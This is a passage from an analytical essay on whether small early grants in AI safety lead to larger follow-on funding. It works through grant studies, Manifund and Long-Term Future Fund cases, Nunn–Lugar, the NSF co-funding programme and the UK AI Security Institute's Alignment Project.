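Large donors also differ from investors in that they don't need a share of what they fund, which removes one obstacle to paying for the test themselves. Howell estimated that an investor who wanted a 30% annual return would have needed about 46% of each firm in exchange for the grant money. No founder could sensibly give up that much for $150,000, so the test needed a subsidy.

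Suppose such a donor thinks an idea has a 30% chance of working. A $2 million grant would produce $5 million worth of good if the idea works and nothing if it doesn't. The expected good is $1.5 million, less than the grant costs, so the donor declines. Suppose also that a $150,000 test would show whether the idea works. The donor would then have a 30% chance of finding a grant worth $3 million more than it costs, which is an average gain of $900,000, or $750,000 after paying for the test. A donor who saw this would pay for the test, so a seed funder is useful when the large donor hasn't noticed the idea, underrates it or can't spare the staff time to arrange a small grant.

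Another reason the energy results may overstate the effect in AI safety is that energy technology needs expensive equipment, while a safety researcher with a laptop and some computing credit can sometimes get a first result in their spare time. The results probably apply best to safety groups that seek money from investors, as Apollo Research did, because those groups, like the energy companies, have to convince investors.

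AI safety funders could run Howell's test on their own grants, but a simple comparison would need about 240 applicants who narrowly won and 240 who narrowly lost to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 19%. Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants in their entire 2025 cycle, most of them far from any cutoff. Several funders would have to pool years of records, including the names and scores of the applicants they rejected.

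## When a first grant keeps, trains or connects people

A first grant can matter even if the project it pays for fails, because the grantee may later start an organisation or take a job in the field. The grant may keep someone in AI safety who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, or give them time to learn. It may also introduce them to future co-founders, employers and funders.

The value of a job that follows a grant needs a separate estimate from that of follow-on funding. An employer that hires a former grantee usually had a vacancy and would otherwise have hired someone else. If the grantee's work is worth $150,000 a year and the runner-up's would have been worth 80% as much, the gain from the hire is $30,000 a year. That gain can be credited to the grant only if the grantee would have been unavailable or less skilled without the grant.

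### Scientists who narrowly won or lost

The best evidence on how early grants affect careers comes from science. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied recent PhDs in the Netherlands who applied for a €250,000 grant. The Dutch research council ranked the applicants and funded everyone above a line, so the researchers could compare people just above it with people just below.

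| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Success rate of those who applied | 44% | 25% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Not counting the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much as the narrow losers from four large grant competitions over eight years, a difference of about €180,000.

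Part of the gap arose because the losers, though still working as academics in the Netherlands, entered fewer competitions. If they had applied for the mid-career grant as often as the winners did and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. That accounts for roughly 30% of the gap. The same calculation with the winners' success rate gives about 50%. Both figures assume that the people who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did.

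The rest of the gap came from the winners' higher success rate, although they published no more papers than the losers and their papers were cited no more often. The first award may have impressed later reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write good proposals.

For a funder, €180,000 of extra money on a grant of €250,000 is a leverage of about 0.7. Even that overstates the effect, because some of the money came from the same research council, which ran two of the four competitions. When a competition has a fixed budget, one applicant's success also leaves less money for the others.

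*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) reports a result that looks like the opposite. It compares American scientists who narrowly won or missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, and all the scientists had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years.

Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. But those who stayed did better work than the narrow winners, judged by citations. In the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. They received about $270,000 less from the NIH in those years, but there was no gap in the following five.

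The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they cover different people. The Dutch averages include people who stopped applying, whereas the American comparison of papers covers only people who applied to the NIH again or received more of its money. If rejection drives out weaker scientists, those who remain will do better on average even if rejection taught them nothing. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until the winners and near-misses had the same dropout rate. The near-misses still did better, so Wang and colleagues suggest that failure may have taught these scientists something or made them work harder.

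### Whether the results hold elsewhere

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) tested both findings on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes, run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the cutoff, 20% of those who won an early grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 18% of those who were turned down. This gap is much smaller than the Dutch one, and the researchers estimate about a 9% chance that the true difference is zero or negative.

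Their statistical model, which covers all the applicants, gives a clearer result. It estimates that 36% of funded applicants of average quality apply again within five years, compared with 29% of unfunded ones. Reviewers didn't reliably give previous winners higher scores. An early grant therefore seems to lead to later money mainly because it keeps people applying, and only a little because of the prestige of having won.

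The evidence for a benefit from failure was weaker. Rejected applicants who tried again had more-cited papers over five years, but not over ten. A reviewer of the preprint, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, pointed out that the effect seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

Traag and colleagues think selection explains the losers' stronger records. Suppose winners apply again whatever their record, while losers apply again only if their recent papers have done well. Returning losers will then have better records than returning winners, even though losing improved nobody's work. Removing the weakest winners doesn't fully solve the problem, because there may not be enough winners with equally strong records to compare with the returning losers.

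Their data cover each applicant at only one funder, so someone who was rejected there but funded elsewhere counts as unfunded. This could make an early grant look more important than it was.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed 814 applicants to Britain's Medical Research Council. Here too, winners later had more research income, but they published no more than rejected applicants and, overall, weren't cited more. Women who won were cited more than women who were rejected. This evidence is weaker because the study adjusted for known differences, such as age and earlier funding, instead of comparing applicants around a cutoff.

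All these grants were far larger than a typical seed grant in AI safety, and most of the applicants had a university to return to. An independent safety researcher who is turned down may have no income, which could make a small grant matter more. But a researcher with good technical skills can often find a job, sometimes in AI safety.

### Robert Long's five weeks

Joel Becker's $7,200 regrant to Robert Long shows how little a grant may need to change to get credit for an organisation. Becker estimated that Long was spending 20 hours a week on interviews, podcasts and looking for work, and wanted him to spend that time on experiments with AI models instead. Over five weeks that came to 100 hours, which Becker rounded up to 120 and paid for at $60 an hour.

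Long gave a similar account in *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, saying he would otherwise talk to journalists, write magazine articles, and apply for funding and jobs. He had just finished a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety and had led a research group on digital minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Becker expected him to continue two papers with or without the money, and wrote, "I don't think Rob needs funding in some sense". Neither Long nor Becker suggested that Long was about to leave the subject.

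In his final report on Manifund, Long credits the grant with helping him finish one of those papers, which he wrote with Ethan Perez. The paper is about whether AI models' statements about themselves could be evidence of their moral status, and it led to a small research programme. The report doesn't mention Eleos AI.

Infobae's *La venganza de los licenciados en filosofía* (2026), a newspaper feature on philosophers in AI, describes Long's career without mentioning the grant. Long wrote his thesis on the philosophy of machine learning, moved to San Francisco as ChatGPT became popular, and worked with the philosopher Jeff Sebo on the welfare of AI systems. He and a colleague then founded Eleos with money from three foundations. A newspaper feature would probably leave out a five-week grant in any case, but the other causes it describes are plausible. Long was already writing a paper with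 Sebo when Becker made the grant, and Becker was less keen on that paper because it involved no experiments.

Large funders have also become interested in the subject itself. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* is a joint call for proposals with Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund. Longview and Macroscopic both fund Eleos. Someone with Long's record would probably have found funding for a similar organisation without the regrant, perhaps somewhat later.

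The grant could still have been worthwhile because it was so small. Other donors brought the total to $12,020, which lowers the follow-on ratio from over 270 to about 166. If Eleos's $2 million would have done 80% as much good elsewhere, the expected gain covers the $12,020 as long as there was at least a 3% chance that Eleos depended on the grant. That is a small chance, but the true one could be smaller still, since 100 hours is a small part of anyone's career.

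### Joseph Bloom and Joel Becker

Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when Manifund's regrantors gave him $25,000 in July 2023. The money paid for another six months. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

The first part of Bloom's research went badly. He was studying AI models that learn from sequences of actions, partly because he overestimated how hard language models would be to understand. In a progress report on Manifund, he wrote that he couldn't claim to have "moved the needle" much, and that other researchers' comments suggested he might need to change direction.

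In *Joseph Bloom*, a series of updates for donors, Bloom describes his move to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. According to Manifund, he used the grant to release SAE Lens, a software library for this work, and to collaborate with Google DeepMind on a related project.

Manifund says the grant made those six months possible, but doesn't say what Bloom would have done without it. He had already managed six months on his own, so he might have continued for a while or found a job in the field. The best reason to credit the grant is that it seems to have supported him while he moved from a disappointing project to a useful one. If he had run out of money in between, he would have been looking for work with much less to show. The grant would also have been less useful if it had tied him to his original plan.

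Joel Becker's case is different because he gave out the money instead of receiving it. He became a regrantor in 2023. In 2025 he joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and he has co-written some of its most discussed work. Manifund cites him as evidence that regranting develops people as well as projects.

Again, nobody says what Becker would have done otherwise. He was already involved in the field, having urged Long to do more experiments for months before making the grant. Practice at judging proposals may have helped him, and a public record of his reasoning may have helped METR to assess him, but he could have got the job without either. The money in his budget went to other people's projects, so training him had a cost only to the extent that he chose those projects less well than a professional would have.

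### Paying people while they learn

Long-Term Future Fund grants often paid people to continue their work before anyone could tell how good it would be. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports such grants to the researcher Alex Turner of $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a full year. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the 2023 grant, disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions but thought the grants to him were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected from approaches Habryka thought unpromising.

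The fund also had to decide how much to pay people to keep them in the field. Habryka's rule of thumb was industry pay minus 30%. He thought much lower pay would lose talented people to companies, while higher pay might attract applicants who mainly wanted a salary without much supervision. After FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor, collapsed in late 2022, he was no longer sure of the rule, because lower pay would have let more projects continue.

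The training programme MATS, then called SERI MATS, received $316,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2022. At the time, it paired promising researchers with mentors for eight weeks. It now also trains people to start organisations. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes a group led by two staff of the funder Halcyon Futures. Some of its fellows build products, and others sort through thousands of people in Halcyon's records to find matches for the companies it backs.

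A training programme can easily overstate its effect by reporting how many former participants work in the field. Suppose a programme has trained 100 people and surveys them all. Sixty reply, and 48 of them (80%) work in AI safety. If only 16 of the 40 who didn't reply work in the field, the true share is 64%. If half of the applicants the programme narrowly rejected also work in the field, it added only 14 people.

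At $30,000 per participant, the programme spent about $47,000 for each person now in the field, but about $214,000 for each person who is there because of the programme. The second figure might still be worth paying, and it leaves out people who would have entered the field anyway but do better work because of their training. A list of organisations that former participants founded should also be compared with what they would have founded without the programme.

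BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, also makes very small grants. It made 77 in a few months, totalling a little over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most paid for computing time to test small models or repeat published experiments. Few participants would probably change careers for $650, but a finished experiment gives employers work they can judge.

### Introductions

Some grants pay directly for people to meet. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund supported a retreat where the winners of an alignment research contest could share their work and talk to professionals. The fund's report gives the cost as $54,543 in one place and $72,000 in another. Asya Bergal, who evaluated the grant, argued that such retreats have a good record of getting people more involved. But the winners were, as she noted, already unusually likely to become involved, so it's impossible to tell from their later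 careers what the retreat added.

An introduction can also make the first grant possible. Two of the four regrantors who first funded Timaeus had links to MATS. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland there, and Ryan Kidd is its co-director, according to his Manifund profile. MATS's funders could therefore claim some of the credit that Manifund claims for Timaeus.

Such claims can involve several steps. In February 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000 to three software engineers, including Austin Chen, to build a forecasting platform called Manifold Markets. The evaluator, Linchuan Zhang, saw the grant chiefly as an investment in the people, who might otherwise have earned money to donate or done something less useful. Chen later worked on Manifund, whose regrantors funded Timaeus. Each extra step adds another guess about what would have happened otherwise.

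### People the funders don't know

Becker heard about Long's plans because they had been housemates for a couple of months in early 2023. He disclosed this, as Manifund's form requires, and what he knew about Long may have made the grant better. But an equally able philosopher who lived elsewhere would not have had this chance of a grant.

Manifund acknowledges that grantmakers' contacts, location and expertise limit which projects they can find, and argues that having many regrantors helps. It counts 22 regrantors, who have made 331 grants to 201 projects. Its list includes the heads of FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety and a researcher at Anthropic. Having many regrantors does help if they know different people, but another person from the same circle will bring in fewer new applicants than someone from outside it.

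BlueDot Impact accepts grant applications only from its own community, which includes anyone who has taken one of its courses. It has sometimes invited people to apply. The restriction reduces the checking staff need to do, since they have already seen many of the applicants work, but it excludes people who learned the subject some other way.

People outside the network are also harder to judge. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan that aimed to bring together about 20 alignment researchers from Britain and America and 20 AI researchers from Japan. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the grant, was comfortable with the British and American guests but found the Japanese ones harder to assess because he didn't know the field there. He still backed the workshop, partly because he knew of few efforts to get leading researchers in Asia interested in AI safety.

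Favouring insiders can lower leverage while making a funder's record look better. Suppose two people each want $20,000, and each might later raise $500,000. The insider has a 60% chance of raising it with the grant and 50% without, because several other funders know her. The outsider has a 30% chance with the grant and 10% without. With grants, the insider succeeds twice as often, but the outsider's grant adds $100,000 in later funding on average, compared with $50,000 for the insider's. Even if checking the outsider costs an extra $5,000, the leverage is 4, compared with 2.5 for the insider.

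The outsider's chances are harder to estimate, and a funder that estimates them badly could lose the whole advantage. Open applications are one way to find outsiders, but they take staff time. The Long-Term Future Fund received 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month by early 2023. It funded about 37% of those it considered between January 2022 and April 2023.

Rejecting applicants can also do harm if some of them stop trying. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, which costs almost nothing and might keep the strongest from giving up. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research offers short bridge grants to promising rejected applicants. Traag and colleagues found that early winners had a smaller advantage there than at other funders, and think the bridge grants may be one reason.

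## When governments pay for what private donors started

Joseph Bloom went from a small private grant to a government job, and projects sometimes move from private to government funding in a similar way. Governments can outspend any foundation on a problem they take seriously, and much of that money would otherwise have gone to something unrelated, so a donor who brings in public money may do a lot of good. But governments can also act without donors, and the officials most willing to meet donors are often those who already planned to act.

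### How donors bring governments in

The oldest method is the pilot, in which a foundation pays for a clinic or a research station and officials copy it once they can see what it costs and whether it works. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed a casebook of foundations' successes and found that pilots for government programmes were common in the early cases but rarer in recent ones.

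Donors also pay to train people who later take government jobs, where they may control budgets far larger than the grants that funded their training. Or they can support work on a policy years before anyone in power wants it. Most such proposals are probably never adopted, but in a crisis officials may have only days to act, and they tend to use a plan that already exists.

The most direct way for a donor to attract government funding is to offer to share the cost, but the announced total can overstate how much new money there is. Suppose an agency already spends $6 million a year on making software reliable. A donor offers $5 million for a new AI safety programme if the agency puts in the same. The agency counts $5 million of its existing grants towards the programme, and the two announce a $10 million programme. If the agency would have funded much the same research anyway, the donor has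 brought in no new public money.

### How donors can displace public money

A donor can also pay for something that a government would otherwise have funded. Officials whose budgets don't cover all their duties will gladly let someone else pay for one of them, but they then have a weaker case when they ask their finance ministry for more money.

*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) describes two grants that carry this risk. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, directed $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, largely for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The tests are for the European Union's AI Office, which was due in August 2026 to gain the power to enforce its rules on the most advanced models. Founders Pledge argues that the office has the legal mandate but lacks the staff and methods to carry it out.

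If the office would otherwise have had no usable tests in August, the grants met a need. If it would have paid for the tests a few months later, the grants made them available sooner and saved the EU some money. The grants could do harm in the long run if the office comes to rely on donors for work that its own budget should cover. A donor can reduce that risk by paying for the first version of a test and agreeing in advance who will pay for the next.

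Sometimes a government adopts donor-supported work without spending much. According to Founders Pledge, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted a common format for recording test results that a coalition of researchers built. Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard based on the format. A follow-on ratio would not count the adoption because it involved no payment.

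### Nunn–Lugar

Philanthropists most often cite the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991, known as Nunn–Lugar after its two Senate sponsors. It let the Pentagon pay to secure and destroy nuclear and chemical weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. The first year's funding was $400 million, transferred from the Pentagon's operations and maintenance accounts, according to the Cato Institute, a critic of the programme. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* puts the cost of the first seven years at just under $3 billion.

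From 1983, Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, funded research on how to avoid nuclear war. The MacArthur Foundation supported many of the same people, and in 1989 it gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, a five-year grant of $5 million. The two foundations' grantees at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford worked on what they called cooperative security, the idea that the United States and the Soviet Union should help each other control their weapons. In 1991 a Harvard team led by Ashton Carter, a physicist, finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up.

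The law passed soon afterwards. The historian Benjamin Soskis collected the participants' accounts for a review of philanthropy's contribution. The dates below come from Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*.

| 1991 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | A coup against Mikhail Gorbachev fails. Sam Nunn meets him in Moscow and comes home worried about the weapons |
| Late October to mid-November | Four Soviet officials and analysts visit Washington and ask for help |
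| 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw an aid proposal that has met strong opposition |
| 19 November | Carter briefs Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting arranged by Carnegie's president, David Hamburg |
| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast |
| 25 November | The Senate passes the new proposal by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President Bush signs it |

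Carter stayed after the first briefing to draft the legislation with the senators' staff. Several senators who had opposed the first proposal voted for the second. Nunn and Lugar called this shift the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had ever seen.

### What the foundations caused

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) says that the Harvard report "led to" the law. The MacArthur Foundation says that studies it supported helped produce the votes. Both claims may be true, but they concern the same law and the same $400 million, so adding them together would count the money twice.

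The failed proposal is an imperfect comparison because the briefing was not the only thing that changed between the two votes. Congress rejected aid in mid-November, heard the briefing, and approved aid two weeks later. In those two weeks, Nunn, a Democrat, also gained a Republican partner. The first proposal had combined weapons security with humanitarian aid, which voters disliked, while the second concentrated on weapons. The senators had also just heard from the Soviet visitors, one of them the deputy minister responsible for atomic energy. A doctoral thesis that Soskis draws on gives these visitors most of the credit for the sense of urgency, and Lugar later stressed the warnings from Russian leaders.

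Nunn had also been worried about the weapons for some time, and when Carter arrived to brief the senators, their staff were already working on a similar scheme. A member of the Harvard group recalled that Carter had not come to pitch any particular programme, and that Nunn's interest had made the researchers work faster. The researchers and the senators therefore influenced each other.

Soskis concludes that Nunn might have got a similar law passed without the report, but almost certainly not as quickly. The foundations may also have contributed to Nunn's interest. His trip to Moscow began with an invitation at an Aspen Institute conference, and Carnegie and MacArthur both paid for Aspen seminars that brought members of Congress together with Soviet experts.

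Many of the witnesses had reason to give the foundations generous credit. Carter and his colleague William Perry were grantees. Nunn later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that has received money from both foundations. But he and Lugar gave their account of the senators' change of mind in the early 1990s, years before that nonprofit existed, and the speed of the change is documented.

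The ratio of follow-on funding to early grants depends almost entirely on which grants and which later funding are counted. Dividing the first $400 million by MacArthur's $5 million grant gives 80, and using the seven-year total gives nearly 600. But Carter's study drew on a decade of work. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports making more than 620 nuclear security grants since 1983, worth about $180 million. If it spent that evenly over some 40 years, about $40 million came before the law. Adding MacArthur's $5 million, some of which Brookings spent after the law passed, makes the total $45 million and lowers the ratios to about 9 and 67. Even $45 million is too low, because MacArthur had made six earlier grants to Brookings and at least one other foundation was paying for similar research.

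If the foundations brought the law forward by six months, they added a little over $200 million of spending at the average rate of the first seven years, or about $5 for each dollar of the $45 million. The extra spending is a poor measure of the benefit, because money that arrived in time was worth much more than the same amount the following summer. The Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks after Bush signed the law, and half a year without American help could have meant stolen or missing weapons.

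### The people who went into government

The foundations' grants also affected how the government ran the programme. Carter became the assistant secretary of defense responsible for it, and Perry became secretary of defense. Carter's list of colleagues who made the programme work, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, includes Laura Holgate, who had been his assistant at Harvard and later ran the programme at the Pentagon. It also includes Jane Wales, the Carnegie officer who had funded his research and later joined the National Security Council.

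In March 1992 Carnegie paid for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Carter, Perry and Hamburg. After the trip, Nunn and Lugar got Congress to extend the programme to housing for displaced Soviet officers, environmental cleanup and the conversion of arms factories. They also persuaded President Bush to support more funding. A trip costs very little compared with ten years of research, but the senators probably wouldn't have taken these experts if they hadn't already known them.

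The case is not especially encouraging for seed funders. Carnegie supported the same circle of people for eight years, rather than making one small grant and waiting, and did so without knowing that the Soviet Union would collapse. Its president also knew the senators well enough to arrange a meeting within a week. Soskis quotes a casebook on foundations, which says that drawing a straight line from the grants to the law would be "a gross oversimplification".

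### Wheat in Mexico

The Rockefeller Foundation's crop research in Mexico is closer to a true pilot. In 1943 the foundation and the Mexican government set up a research office inside the agriculture ministry. Norman Borlaug, who joined the following year, bred wheat that resisted disease and yielded much more, and Mexico soon stopped depending on imported wheat. The work grew into an international research centre in 1966. In 1971 the World Bank, United Nations agencies, governments and foundations formed a group to fund that centre and others like it.

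The money is easier to trace here than with Nunn–Lugar, because governments ended up paying for the institutes that the foundations had built. Governments could also see what they were buying, because harvests are easy to measure. It is harder to know whether they would have built similar institutes without the foundations' example. Rich countries were worried about famine in the 1960s and had money for foreign aid, so some of it would probably have gone to crop research anyway.

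Rockefeller's first spending in Mexico was also larger than a small seed grant, because the foundation sent its own scientists and supported them for many years. The international group formed nearly three decades after that work began. Many AI safety funders expect the critical period to be far shorter.

### Fields that missed the money

Foundations' casebooks make every method look good because they collect successes. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined the growth of several young fields, including bioethics, geriatrics and the conservative legal movement. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, he concludes that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. Most of his cases are fields that did grow, so they can't show how often the same methods fail.

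Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, is one of two cases listed under "failure modes". Enthusiasts have paid for it since the 1960s, but no large public funder followed. A government would naturally have consulted cryobiologists, who study how living tissue survives freezing. In 1982 their professional society barred people who practised cryonics from membership.

The other, molecular nanotechnology, is more instructive because public funding did follow. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in a 1986 book, in which he imagined machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule. A small nonprofit, the Foresight Institute, promoted it. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has since spent billions of dollars. Nearly all the money went to chemists, physicists and engineers who study very small structures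 and had little interest in Drexler's machines. Some of them, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, thought the machines were impossible.

Someone who gave to the Foresight Institute in 1990 funded a project that later received almost no money from the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Counting the whole initiative as follow-on funding would therefore greatly overstate the return on that gift, although Drexler may have helped to make politicians excited about the subject. The same thing could happen in AI safety, because a government might use the word "safety" for research on reliable software or self-driving cars. That research may be useful but do little about the dangers that the first donors had in mind.

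### The National Science Foundation programme

The clearest case of co-funding in AI safety is the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, ran it with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals from February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024.

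NSF asked for research fairly close to what the donors wanted. It sought ways to design AI systems that researchers can show, with high confidence, to be safe, including systems that withstand extreme events and tools that monitor for unsafe behaviour. This covers part of what philanthropists mean by AI safety, along with a good deal of ordinary engineering.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, which Cooper (2024) reports went to 11 projects, an average of almost $1 million each. NSF called the whole sum its own investment and didn't say how much came from Open Philanthropy. If all $5 million went into these awards, the government added $5.9 million, or $1.18 for each private dollar. If half was kept for the second deadline, the government added $8.4 million to $2.5 million of private money, or about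 $3.40 per private dollar.

Neither figure measures leverage, which depends on what NSF would have funded otherwise. Congress sets NSF's budget, so the agency's share almost certainly came out of other research, most likely in computer science. That is acceptable to a donor who cares more about AI safety than about the research that lost funding. But NSF might have funded some of the same projects through its ordinary competitions. If it would have spent half of the $5.9 million on similar work anyway, the leverage on the full $5 million falls to about 0.6.

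The grant may have been worthwhile even with a ratio this low. Working with NSF let Open Philanthropy use the agency's reviewers and reach university researchers who might never have applied to a foundation. Universities also value NSF awards when hiring and promoting, so the awards may have made safety a more respectable subject for young computer scientists.

The programme didn't last, at least under its own name. NSF has archived its page, and the call's last deadline was in January 2024. Some of the research may continue with other NSF money. This would disappoint a donor who hoped that $5 million would create a permanent public programme, unless the first awards helped researchers win safety grants elsewhere.

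### Where the UK's institute came from

The UK AI Security Institute is a much larger example. The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which took its present name in 2025.

Private donors had already supported some of the people and organisations that the taskforce relied on. Its advisory board included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. The taskforce's first partners included the centre's model-testing team, which later became METR, and the Center for AI Safety, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy also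 supported. In another documented link, Bloom received a regrant and later joined the institute.

When the government wanted to test AI models, it could find people who had spent several years thinking about how to do it. Similarly, in 1991, Carter's study was ready when the senators started to write their law. The institute probably started faster, and paid more attention to extreme risks, than it would have if nobody had funded the field beforehand.

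It is harder to show that donors caused the institute to exist. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and by the spring of 2023 many governments were looking for a response. Hogarth was already writing publicly about the dangers of AI. Much of the institute's expertise also came from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at DeepMind, and Leung had worked at OpenAI. Britain could have hired people like these and set up a testing body without philanthropists' help, although it might have concentrated on more familiar problems, such as bias or privacy.

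Other countries soon created institutes of their own, but several were following Britain's example, so this is weak evidence that Britain would have created one in any case. The officials who planned the taskforce could help by saying which papers and advisers they used in the spring of 2023. With Nunn–Lugar, this kind of testimony showed that the senators' staff were already drafting a scheme.

Even with a strong case that philanthropy as a whole deserves credit, a small funder would struggle to show that any one grant does. Dozens of grants supported the people the taskforce consulted, and another grantee could have done the same job as most of them. The best candidates for credit are grants that paid for a method the institute later used, or for a person it would have struggled to replace.

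### A government that brought in private money

The government organised the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's grant programme for research on making AI systems do what people intend, before companies and foundations added money, which is the reverse of the usual order. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Six more backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, then helped bring the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Resolution later gave the total as £30 million in its launch post.

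More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. The institute asked 101 of them for full proposals, worked with them on their plans and budgets, and chose 60. They include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the results of training easier to predict. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, also received an award. Some of these researchers might have been reluctant to apply to a small AI safety charity.

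The government had three advantages as a first funder. A company that wants to support outside safety research can give to a public body without choosing among 800 applicants itself or being suspected of favouritism. The institute's staff can judge the science. And like a large seed gift, the £15 million already committed showed that the programme would go ahead.

The increase from £15 million to £27 million doesn't show that the government caused the extra £12 million. OpenAI might have spent its £5.6 million on alignment research anyway, inside or outside the company. Its contribution was much more valuable if the money would otherwise have gone to making products than if it came from an existing research budget.

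The Alignment Project's first £15 million wasn't all British public money. The AI Security Institute lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures among the original backers, along with a Canadian government institute and two British public funding bodies. It gives no individual amounts except OpenAI's. A seed funder whose grantee later wins an Alignment Project award therefore can't count the whole award as government money. Some of it may come from the same small group of philanthropists who fund the rest of the field, and Halcyon Futures could have funded both the seed grant and part of the later award.

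Three of Resolution's founders came from the institute, so the public helped pay to prepare the people Coefficient Giving backed with its $160 million grant, much as donors had once paid for work that the institute used.

### Private grants alongside public ones

Public programmes also leave gaps that a small private grant can fill. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund for research on AI security, with awards of £50,000 to £200,000. The institute asks applicants to propose work that wouldn't happen without the award, which few private funders ask for so plainly. But only universities and nonprofits can apply, not researchers working alone. The institute also normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on agreed milestones.

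By the fund's timetable, a project starts roughly ten to twelve weeks after the application. A new nonprofit that spends £10,000 a month would need about £40,000 to keep its staff until the first payment. A seed grant of that size could let the group accept a £200,000 award it would otherwise have to turn down, which would be a leverage of 5. If the group has already won the award, a loan would also cover these costs, and the lender could get the money back.

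Private donors can also try to protect existing public funding. Founders Pledge says that political support for the UK's AI safety work has weakened under the current government. In the first half of 2026 it directed $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the institute and the country's wider position on AI safety. The grant is very small compared with the budgets at stake. If it raised the chance of another £27 million Alignment Project by one percentage point, that alone would add £270,000 in expected public and private funding. But nobody could detect a change that small from polls or newspaper articles, so a donor could make the same argument for almost any campaign. Founders Pledge was also asking for donations on the page where it described the grant.

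## What followed the AI safety grants made before 2023

Grants made in 2015 or 2019 are old enough to judge by what followed. Two of the early programmes published lists of their recipients, so we can compare the well-known successes with the other projects funded at the same time.

### The Future of Life Institute's 37 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute opened a competition for the first $6 million. Nearly 300 applicants entered, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), and they asked for $105 million in total. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it had read the proposals and thought that good ones would otherwise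 go unfunded, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

The Future of Life Institute chose 37 projects to fund. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total as $7.1 million, but the grants it lists add up to $6.7 million. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a page on the institute's current website, gives the total as $6.5 million. The smallest grant was $20,000 and the largest was $1.5 million, for an Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. About half the grants were for $125,000 or less.

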